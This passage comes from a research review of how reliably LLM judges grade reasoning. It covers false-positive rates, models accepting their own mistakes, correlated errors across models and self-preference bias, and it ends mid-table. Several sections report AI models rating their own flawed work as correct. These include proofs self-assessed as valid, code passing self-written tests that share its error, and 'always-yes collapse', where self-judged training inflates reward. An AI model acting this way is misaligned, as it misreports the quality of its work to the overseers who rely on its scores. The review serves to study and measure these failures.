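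GPT-4.1 gave the most heavily cut solutions an average score of 2.95 when it saw only the remaining steps and 2.17 when it also saw the missing ones. The model, scoring guide and solutions were the same, so the judge seems to overlook some missing steps unless it is shown them. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges mistake smooth text for complete text. Their experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because they did not vary how smoothly the remaining steps read.

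### Steps with altered logic

Mittal and Arike's other tests replaced a step instead of deleting one. An LLM rewrote one middle step of each solution so that it still looked natural but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The judge read the solution only up to and including that step, then decided whether the step followed. To measure false alarms, the researchers repeated the test with the original step in place. The paper uses "false positive" for a sound step that the judge flags, so the table converts its figures.

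| Judge | False positives (planted errors accepted) | False alarms (sound steps rejected) | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | Expected score if 90% of steps are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted errors, but partly because it rejected many steps, including nearly three in ten sound ones. The fourth column gives the slope of the straight-line formula for the expected score, which the paper also uses to compare the judges. By that measure, o4-mini is the best of the three and DeepSeek-V3.1 is the worst.

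None of these judges shows the general leniency that Jain and colleagues found across 14 judges of programming feedback. If the rates held elsewhere, GPT-4.1 would overstate an average step score only when fewer than about 60% of the steps were sound. The threshold would be 43% for o4-mini and 15% for DeepSeek-V3.1. All three would score mostly sound reasoning too low.

Some of the false alarms may come from the prompt. The version printed in the paper gives the judge the earlier steps but not the question, and it requires everything needed to derive the step to be in that context. A sound step that uses a number from the question could therefore look unsupported.

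In a separate test, the judges read the whole altered solution and named the first step that did not follow, or reported that every step did. They rejected most of the altered solutions, but they also rejected many of the originals.

| Judge | Altered solutions rejected | Rejected for the right step | Original solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
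| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

A judge that rejects half of all sound solutions will reject many flawed ones by luck, so the middle column is more informative than the first. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* counts a rejection only when the judge finds the altered step. By that standard, the judges missed between 32% and 44% of the errors. When they named the wrong step, they tended to pick one too early in the solution. Mittal and Arike think the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. If so, a false alarm on an early step can hide a false positive on a later one, because the judge rejects the solution and nobody learns that it would have accepted the real error.

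The two tests also allow a rough check on the arithmetic of requiring every step to pass. At GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate for single steps, a sound 13-step solution would pass 13 independent checks only 21% of the time. GPT-4.1 passed 45% of sound solutions when it read them whole. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures are 1% and 51%. The prompts differed and the solutions ranged from 8 to 30 steps, but multiplying single-step rates is clearly a poor way to predict how often a judge passes sound solutions it reads whole.

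Mittal and Arike looked most closely at o4-mini, which accepted about 36 of the 450 planted errors. The steps it wrongly accepted had fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words, such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", than the ones it caught. It accepted 5% of the steps where the rewrite changed an operator and 7% where it changed a number, but 19% of the 37 steps with moderately heavy rewording. When o4-mini accepted a flawed step, its explanation tended to affirm that the step "directly follows" without checking anything in particular. When it caught an error, it was more likely to name a contradiction. A judge can compare a wrong number directly with the earlier steps, but a wrong claim in words may only have to sound reasonable. Because o4-mini accepted so few errors, these patterns are tentative and need further testing.

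### When the answer comes out right

A judge may also accept a flawed step more readily when the solution reaches the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* examines solutions with flawed steps but right answers, which it calls false positives even if a judge rejects them.

Human annotators sorted the flaws they found in the correct-answer solutions of a 4-billion-parameter model, which the researchers themselves had fine-tuned by rewarding correct final answers only:

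| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required condition | dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | the right value appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 |
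| Error with no effect on the answer | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are hard for even a careful reader to see. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The model was given the point's position after six rounds and had to find where it started. It mistook each of the three operations for a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right, because any even number of rounds returns a point to its starting position. Every line of the calculation was also a correct reflection or shift, so the only error was in the number of rounds.

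In a miracle step, a model reaches an answer it hasn't derived. To investigate how, the researchers asked the model for answers alone and collected its 64 most likely candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step and 63% for those where it had made another kind of flaw. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had memorised some answers during training, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

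Stronger models do this too. The researchers picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and human annotators checked the solutions of four leading models from 2025. Among solutions with the right answer, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The questions were chosen to provoke such flaws, so these are not typical rates. The annotators also found o4-mini's terse solutions hard to assess, which may have raised its figure.

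A correct answer does not always lead the judge to accept a solution. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with human labels on 859 solutions. Gemini accepted only 9 of the 304 flawed solutions (a false-positive rate of 3%) and rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 17%). It passed 55% of all the solutions, while the annotators considered 65% sound, so its score was about ten points too low. The paper states that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, but by these counts about a quarter of the solutions it rejected were sound.

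The prompt probably explains part of this strictness. It describes all six kinds of flaw and how each can still lead to the right answer, and it instructs the judge to look for them. A judge with that warning has little reason to treat a correct answer as evidence of correct reasoning. But the warning isn't enough on its own. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller judge, reached an F1 of only 0.55 at identifying flawed solutions, even with the flaw categories in its prompt. Gemini's counts work out to an F1 of 0.85, though the two may have graded different solutions. *Hard2Verify*, whose step labels took more than 500 hours of human work, similarly found that many open-source judges could not match the larger proprietary ones on harder problems.

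Neither study isolates the effect of the final answer. To do that, a study would have to pair solutions that share the same flawed step, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, and compare how often the judge accepts the step in each. So far, the evidence that a right answer makes a judge more likely to accept a flawed step comes mainly from individual cases.

One of the clearest cases comes from *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared LLM judges with expert graders on school mathematics exams. A student had to pick two conditions that fix a triangle, then find its area. The student cited the law of cosines, stated that all three sides were 3 and gave the correct area, but showed none of the algebra and never explained why the triangle was unique. The expert gave 9 marks out of 14, while Gemini 3 Pro gave all 14. It identified the missing algebra, but its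 explanation stated that citing the law "implies this step was performed". The judge filled a gap in the student's work and took the correct result as grounds for doing so.

A promising method can also lead a judge to accept flawed work, even without a right answer. Another student wrote down some relations for a sequence, reached a value for part 1 without establishing what the question required, and left part 2 blank. The expert gave 1 mark out of 14. Gemini gave 7, describing the fragment as a valid alternative method.

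### Noticing an error but barely penalising it

In other cases from the same study, the judge found the error and still gave a high mark. A student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini's explanation called this a major error but gave credit for most of the later work because it followed correctly from the wrong function. The explanation also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question. Gemini gave the solution 11 out of 14, and the expert gave it 2.

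A fourth student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one times a fixed number. The student checked only the first three terms and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both mistakes and deducted one mark for the first and three for the second. It gave the student 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Better error detection would not fix these two grades, because Gemini had already described the mistakes correctly. If a benchmark set the pass mark at 70%, both solutions would pass with Gemini and fail with the expert, so they would enter the score as false positives.

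Whether Gemini was wrong depends partly on what the score should measure. Teachers often give follow-through marks, which credit later work that is correct given an earlier mistake. A step-by-step coherence score similarly credits each step that follows from the ones before it. The trigonometry solution has one bad step and perhaps several good ones, so a high average could be right under that rule, but the solution scores zero if every step must pass. The exam's marking scheme gave no credit for the parts that depended on the mistake, and Gemini had that scheme in its prompt, so its mark was too high for this exam.

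Mao and colleagues built the benchmark from handwritten answers to 14 high-school problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. They transcribed the answers, translated them into English and selected 16 per problem, or 224 in all. For comparison, they had various language models, mostly small, write 224 solutions to the same problems in the style of a student. Experts marked these in the same way. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the response, and had to reason before giving a mark.

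| Judge | Student solutions: exact mark | Student solutions: off by 2 or more | Model-written solutions: exact mark | Model-written solutions: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second human grader re-marked 50 of the student solutions, gave the same mark on 82% of them, and never differed from the first grader by 2 or more marks. A vague marking scheme therefore can't explain the judges' errors.

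These figures measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so they don't prove that the judges were lenient overall. Gemini's 64 largest disagreements with the experts give some indication of the direction. In 26, they disagreed over how heavily to penalise a mistake, and the paper reports that Gemini often gave follow-through credit that the scheme did not allow. Another 20 involved logical gaps that the experts penalised more severely, and the remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. The paper doesn't report how many of the 64 marks were too high. Gemini's marks were too high in all four cases that the paper describes in detail, but the researchers chose those cases to illustrate the problem.

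More careful instructions didn't help. When the prompt told Gemini to verify the work before marking it, the share of student solutions it misjudged by 2 or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Telling it to follow the student's own line of reasoning first raised the share to 33.9%, and taking a vote among several runs raised it to 31.2%. Even when shown two marked examples from the same problem, Gemini and Qwen gave the exact mark less than 40% of the time. If the judge were mainly overlooking errors, an extra round of checking should have reduced the misjudgments. The result fits the view that the judge applies a different standard of severity, although a badly designed prompt could also explain it.

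All four judges did better on model-written solutions than on student-written ones, though DeepSeek-V3.2 improved only a little. Mao and colleagues think this is because models make more predictable mistakes. They used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate how expected each step was in the flawed parts of the solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, model-written steps averaged 0.33 and student-written steps 0.11. This compares two whole sets of solutions, so it doesn't show that, among the students' solutions, the judges did worse on the less predictable ones.

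Messy presentation doesn't seem to cause the errors. The researchers rewrote 72 badly misjudged student solutions in a standard format, and Gemini was still off by 2 or more on 89% of them. Transcription and translation could still play a part, since the model-written solutions went through neither, and a rewrite can't restore what was lost in those steps.

### Planted and natural errors

Only Mittal and Arike's rates come from planted errors. The other studies used mistakes that arose naturally. *LogicGraph* used models' flawed proofs for artificial puzzles, *Hard2Verify* and the work on miracle steps also used models' mistakes, and *RealMath-Eval* used mistakes by both students and models.

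With planted errors, the researcher knows where the flaw is and can compare the same solution with and without it. Natural errors have to be found by experts, who can miss some. But the label on a planted error can also be wrong. In one of Mittal and Arike's examples, the rewrite changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is still true, so whether it breaks the argument depends on what comes before it. Their main evidence that the rewrites are flawed is indirect: the instructions to the rewriting model, the kinds of edit it made, and the fact that all three judges caught 80% of them. If some of the rewritten steps still follow, the true false-positive rates are lower than the reported ones.

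Planted errors could also be easier to catch than natural ones when a judge reads the whole solution. A planted error changes one step and leaves the rest alone, so if the altered step subtracts 19x and the next line contains the result of adding it, the judge can spot the mismatch. A model that subtracts by mistake will usually carry the wrong result forward, so the later steps are consistent with the error. This difference matters less for the single-step rates, because the later steps are hidden from the judge.

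A judge's overall false-positive rate also depends on the mix of errors, even if its rate for each kind of error stays the same. More than half of the planted errors were a changed number or operator, which o4-mini rarely missed. Many of the flaws in solutions with right answers were skipped conditions, unproved assumptions and rules drawn from a few cases, which often leave every visible calculation correct.

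Natural errors may not always produce more false positives than planted ones. In the miracle-steps study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the naturally flawed solutions, a lower rate than any judge had on the planted single-step errors. But it was a different model, its prompt warned it about those flaws, and it graded whole solutions instead of single steps. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same judge with the same prompt on planted and natural errors in solutions to the same problems. Even a rate measured on natural errors applies only to similar work. For example, Gemini 3 Pro misjudged students' solutions by 2 or more marks over twice as often as it did models' solutions to the same 14 problems.

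## Why a model tends to accept its own mistakes

A model that grades its own reasoning can catch one-off mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch mistakes it would repeat. A self-graded coherence score is therefore partly circular, and more so when the model would repeat a larger share of its mistakes.

### Slips and held beliefs

In step 2 of the tank solution, the responder adds 2 litres an hour to 2 hours instead of multiplying them. If it normally multiplies rates by times and wrote the plus sign by accident, the mistake is a slip, and the same model will probably notice it when grading. But if the model generally adds in such problems, it will add again when it checks the step and find nothing wrong. The mistake is then a held belief, meaning an error that the model repeats whenever it works through the same point. The term describes a pattern in the model's output, not a mental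 state.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an engineering task about how a material hardens as it deforms, in which the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters. It then used the same misinterpretation to calculate its tests' expected results, so the program passed its tests but was still wrong. The study classified how self-checking went wrong in failed submissions. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculations meant to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. Less often, in 15 cases, the model changed its program after testing and never checked the new version. Because the study classified only failures, these figures don't show how often self-checking worked.

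### An illustrative model of self-grading

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose half of model A's steps are sound. Of its flawed steps, 60% rest on held beliefs and 40% are slips. When model A grades itself, it accepts 95% of the flawed steps that rest on held beliefs and 20% of the slips:

self-grading false-positive rate = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65

Now let a different model do the grading. It shares 30% of the held beliefs, so 18% of the flawed steps look right to it for the same reason they looked right to model A. It accepts the other 82% at the rate for slips:

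other judge's false-positive rate = 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.335

Both judges accept 95% of sound steps. The table also includes model B, a better responder, on the assumption that the other judge has the same error rates for it.

| Responder | True share of sound steps | Judge | False-positive rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | model A | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Model A | 0.50 | other judge | 0.335 | 0.64 |
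| Model B | 0.60 | other judge | 0.335 | 0.70 |

Model B reasons better, but model A scores about ten points higher because it graded itself. Model B would need a true score of about 0.76 to tie.

If all of model A's flawed steps rested on beliefs it held, its false-positive rate would be 0.95, the same as its sensitivity. Its expected score would then be 0.95 whether 10% or 90% of its steps were sound. The score would measure how often the model agrees with itself and would give no information about whether its steps were valid.

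Repeating a check removes only random errors, so here it helps only with slips. If model A had to accept a step three times, its false-positive rate would fall only from 0.65 to 0.57. This assumes that its verdicts on slips are independent and that it gives the same verdict every time on held beliefs.

The example is simplified. Real errors don't divide neatly into two kinds, since a model may repeat an error in four attempts out of ten. The other judge will also have learned some falsehoods, which can lead it to reject sound steps and give lower scores.

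### Mistakes that return on a second attempt

One way to separate slips from held beliefs is to ask a model the same question again without showing it the first answer, because a held belief should return and a slip usually should not. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When the first answer was wrong, the new answer was the same as the original error, or compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. This figure probably overstates the share of held beliefs, because a second wrong answer must match the first when a question has only two possible answers.

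The researchers also showed each model its own answers in a fresh context and asked whether they were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. This was partly because they couldn't read the images well, since about half of all their verdicts were wrong. To separate this weakness from the effect of self-grading, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without revealing which model had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges in general accepted each model's errors. The invented rates of 0.65 and 0.335 give an odds ratio of 3.7, within that range.

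The 71.0% figure may not carry over to other subjects. Jin and colleagues compared five models and found false-positive rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. They also tested answers, not reasoning steps. Even so, the models repeated most of their errors without seeing their earlier work, which is direct evidence that a fresh context doesn't remove the problem.

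### Answering a question and judging an answer

If judges accept flawed work because they hold the same mistaken beliefs, they should do worst at judging answers to questions they would get wrong themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on individual questions. Eleven models answered questions from 21 sets of tasks, then judged three other models' answers to the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, the judges did much better on questions they had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an F1 score of 88.8% on those questions and 32.7% on the rest.

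Much of that gap arises instead because the judges tended to call answers correct. They scored best when the answer they were judging was correct, whether or not they could answer the question themselves. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly, which removes the linear effect of whether the judged answer was right. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and benchmark and never reached 0.5, so knowing the answer to a question helps a judge grade it only a little.

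The judges leaned towards "correct", which produced many false positives. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. They accepted wrong answers even when they had got the question right themselves. In those cases, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%. The paper describes this score as both accuracy and F1, so they accepted roughly 40% of these wrong answers if it is accuracy, or 57% if it is F1. A shared belief can hardly explain these errors, because the judge had just produced the right answer. Reading a worked-out wrong answer probably influenced the verdict.

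The weak correlation counts against a simple version of the held-belief account, in which a judge solves the problem and compares answers. It doesn't rule out a role for held beliefs in self-grading. Lin and colleagues recorded whether a judge's own answer was wrong, but not whether it was the *same* wrong answer as the one under review. A judge with a different wrong answer has reason to reject the response. Their judges also graded only other models' answers. This partial correlation can't be calculated for a model grading its own answers, because the judge's answer and the judged answer are the same.

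Lin and colleagues also gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved the judging of models that had answered more than half of the questions correctly. Such a reference would be useless in self-grading, because it would be the same answer that is being graded.

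### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different judge avoids the circularity only if its mistakes differ from the responder's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Some wrong options would probably mislead almost any model, but a different judge is likely to miss those mistakes too.

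The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The false-positive rate is then the chance that the judge also misses a question the responder missed, multiplied by the chance that, when both are wrong, they choose the same option. If a judge missed half of the questions a responder missed, and chose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the rate would be 30%. A model that served as its own answer key would score 100%, however many questions it got wrong.

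In the experiment, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, because a judge used this way rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. These rejections are false alarms, and false positives occur when the judge and the model make the same mistake. The experiment is an extreme case, since LLM judges normally read the response and, as Lin and colleagues found, don't simply compare it with their own answer.

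Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges read free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. They measured how similarly two models behave with this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more than their accuracy implies. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After controlling for the responder's accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

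One of their cases resembles the ranking reversal in the invented example. The judge Qwen2.5-72B scored a smaller model from its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. If their true free-text accuracies were the same, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of the Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of the Llama model's. Both models probably did worse without multiple-choice options, which would make those minimum rates higher.

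*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) measured false-positive rates using open models on nine benchmarks. Models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when the text of their solutions was more similar. Models that solved more problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

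Better solvers have a higher false-positive rate on their own work, and the difference between slips and held beliefs may explain why. Among the newer models in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If such checks remove slips before the model finishes, the remaining errors will mostly come from held beliefs. In the invented example, removing every slip would raise model A's true score from 0.50 to 0.70, but it would also raise its self-grading false-positive rate from 0.65 to 0.95. Another explanation is that strong models make their remaining errors on hard questions, where any judge would struggle. The comparison with other families doesn't show which explanation is right, because their solutions also include errors on easier questions.

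More recent judges may have fewer errors in common. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the wrong verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But those figures combine false positives with false alarms, and they compare judges with one another, so they don't show how often a judge shares the responder's mistake.

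### Models that approve their own faulty proofs

Written proofs are closer to what a coherence score is meant to assess, because a judge can't grade them by comparing final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. When they asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The paper gives no false-positive rate for either observation.

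The model could probably have found many of these flaws. The verifier was also a DeepSeek model, which the researchers had trained to match experts' scores for proofs. If a closely related model could find the flaws easily after that training, the proof-writer may have approved its proof more because of how it was trained, or because it had just written the proof it had to assess, than because of fixed misconceptions about mathematics. A model can therefore behave as if it held a belief that further training would remove.

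In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 misgraded 28.9% of o3's own proofs, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of the proofs in two other groups. One o3 proof that it marked too generously had several correct manipulations but rewrote a key condition wrongly, which led to the false conclusion that a whole range of values worked. The 28.9% includes marks that were too low as well as too high, so it is not a false-positive rate. Across all the proofs, the grader marked 12.2% too low by more than one point and 10.8% too high.

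A high false-positive rate on a model's own proofs doesn't prove that authorship matters, because a weak judge may accept almost anything. GPT-4.1 wrote none of the solutions in *Hard2Verify*, but judging by its published scores, it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and 86% of the flawed ones. Among the stronger judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of flaws in its own solutions. *Hard2Verify* also found that weaker models' errors were easier to catch, so part of that difference may come from the kind of error rather than who made it.

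*QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, provides evidence against a large effect. It compared LLM judges' scores with those of human experts and tested whether judges favoured proofs from their own model family. It controlled for the experts' scores and each judge's general strictness, and found that the family effect was negligible compared with the judges' leniency in particular areas of mathematics. The analysis averages scores across sound and flawed proofs, so it could understate a bias that appears only when the proof is flawed. It also groups models by family, and a judge may share fewer mistakes with other models in its family than with itself.

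### When a second look works

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku grid, which can be checked in one pass through its rows, columns and boxes. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) applies this argument to proofs. It uses copies of one model to write and grade the proofs, and each grading call starts with a clean context. The paper limits the argument to verdicts of correct or incorrect. A grader that can't solve the problem may still spot an invalid step, but it can't be trusted to measure how close a failed proof came to succeeding. Self-graded coherence scores on a scale from 1 to 5 may be unreliable for the same reason.

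Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking by how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. The benefit was larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where a judge needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it. When models graded their own answers, the benefit was small on every kind of task.

*VeriHarness* (2026) lists four reasons why a model may still check its own work better than it produced it. Each works differently on slips and held beliefs:

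- A judge can concentrate on a single claim, which mainly helps with slips.
- Several attempts at the same task may disagree and reveal a point that needs checking. A held belief that appears in every attempt produces no disagreement.
- Looking up a source or running a calculation can contradict a held belief, because the evidence comes from outside the model.
- Written procedures based on past failures can direct the judge to a requirement that every attempt missed.

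Training can also make self-checking more accurate. Shao and colleagues trained their proof-writing model to assess its own proofs by rewarding honest assessments. For a response in the required format, the reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The separate verifier supplied the proof score. The self-assessment score depended on how closely the model's own mark matched the verifier's and on whether the flaws the model described were real. If the verifier gave a proof 0, the model earned nothing if it claimed full marks, but up to 0.24 if it gave itself 0 and described the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1.

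After training, the model wrote and revised 32 proofs for each of 31 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The proofs it graded highest also scored well above average with the verifier. But the model had started as a copy of the verifier and had learned to match its grades, so this test could count a shared mistake as a success.

Human experts provided a more independent check. In a larger search, one model wrote, checked and revised the proofs, and the experts then marked the best one for each problem. They judged that the model had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs for these solved problems had all passed 64 out of 64 of the model's own checks. On the other problems, the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. This suggests that the trained model made few false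 positives on its best proofs, though the paper gives no rate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that training made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions, but that gain could come from fewer false positives, fewer false alarms or both.

Self-checking can improve a system and still produce an inflated score. In the invented example, discarding every step that model A rejects would raise the share of sound steps from 50% to 59%, even though model A's self-graded score of 0.80 is 30 points too high. Filtering with the other judge would raise the share to 74%. A filter helps whenever the judge accepts a larger share of sound steps than of flawed ones, but an accurate score needs much lower error rates or a correction for them.

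A model can also become a more lenient judge of its own responses if its verdicts are used as its training reward, a result *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls "always-yes collapse". When the judge is separate and fixed, the responder can increase its reward only by writing responses that the judge scores higher. When the responder and judge share the same parameters, training can also increase the reward by making the judge give higher scores to the responses the model already writes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* guards against this by having a separate verifier score both the proof and the self-assessment.

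Errors can persist even without further training. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which each medical-image model revised its answers using its own verdicts and explanations. Depending on the dataset, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start, while 67% to 96% were still wrong at the end and accepted by the model that gave them.

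## Measuring self-preference apart from real quality

A judge that scores its own reasoning above other models' may be right, so researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge to show self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models favoured their own responses more, but that much of this preference matched a real difference in quality. Judges still picked their own wrong responses, particularly on tasks they had done badly.

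### Taking quality out of the comparison

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, have a judge compare its own response with another model's and pick the better one. Three other LLMs make the same comparison, and their combined verdict serves as the "gold" judgment. The researchers then calculate the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

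DBG score = judge's win rate for its own responses − gold win rate for the same responses

The DBG score is based on the assumption that a judge picks its own response with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap between the two responses, b is the judge's bias and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), which is zero when b is zero.

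Subtracting the gold win rate can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own responses against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Without the gold rate, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself, because Llama as judge gave Qwen's responses only 50.0%. The gold judges are also fallible, and agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons between two Llama models.

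A DBG score above zero doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that picks at random can get one too. Such a judge gives its own responses a win rate of 50%, so if their gold win rate is 8%, its DBG score is 42 points. The score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, both paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but poor judging by the small ones would produce the same trend.

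Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measure quality with human scores and allow for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. They fit a regression:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

Here α is a common starting point, δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and η is an adjustment for the criterion. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. γ is the judge's self-preference, the bonus it gives its own work at a fixed human score. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the other terms at zero, a response that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model that wrote it and 0.40 from an unrelated judge with the same β.

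Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each answer. The self-preference bonus was positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was larger on logical correctness than on most other criteria. The effects were small, but the models' average scores were also close together, mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. A 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the bias.

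If the human scores miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression can count that part as self-preference. The annotators' agreement was low after correcting for chance (an average of 0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of LLMs from other families.

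A single bonus also averages over good and bad responses, so it doesn't show how often a judge accepts its own flawed work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure that directly:

self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs

"Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is equally lenient with all models gets a ratio of 1 however lenient it is.

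### Twelve judges on criteria a program can check

In rubric-based evaluation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each written criterion, or rubric. Pombal and colleagues used 12 models as both responders and judges on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether a model's code passed each test. A program determined the correct verdicts on both benchmarks.

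The table gives detailed LiveCodeBench results, then the ratios on IFEval and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics.

| Judge | Accuracy | False positives, own code | False positives, unrelated models' code | Ratio | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
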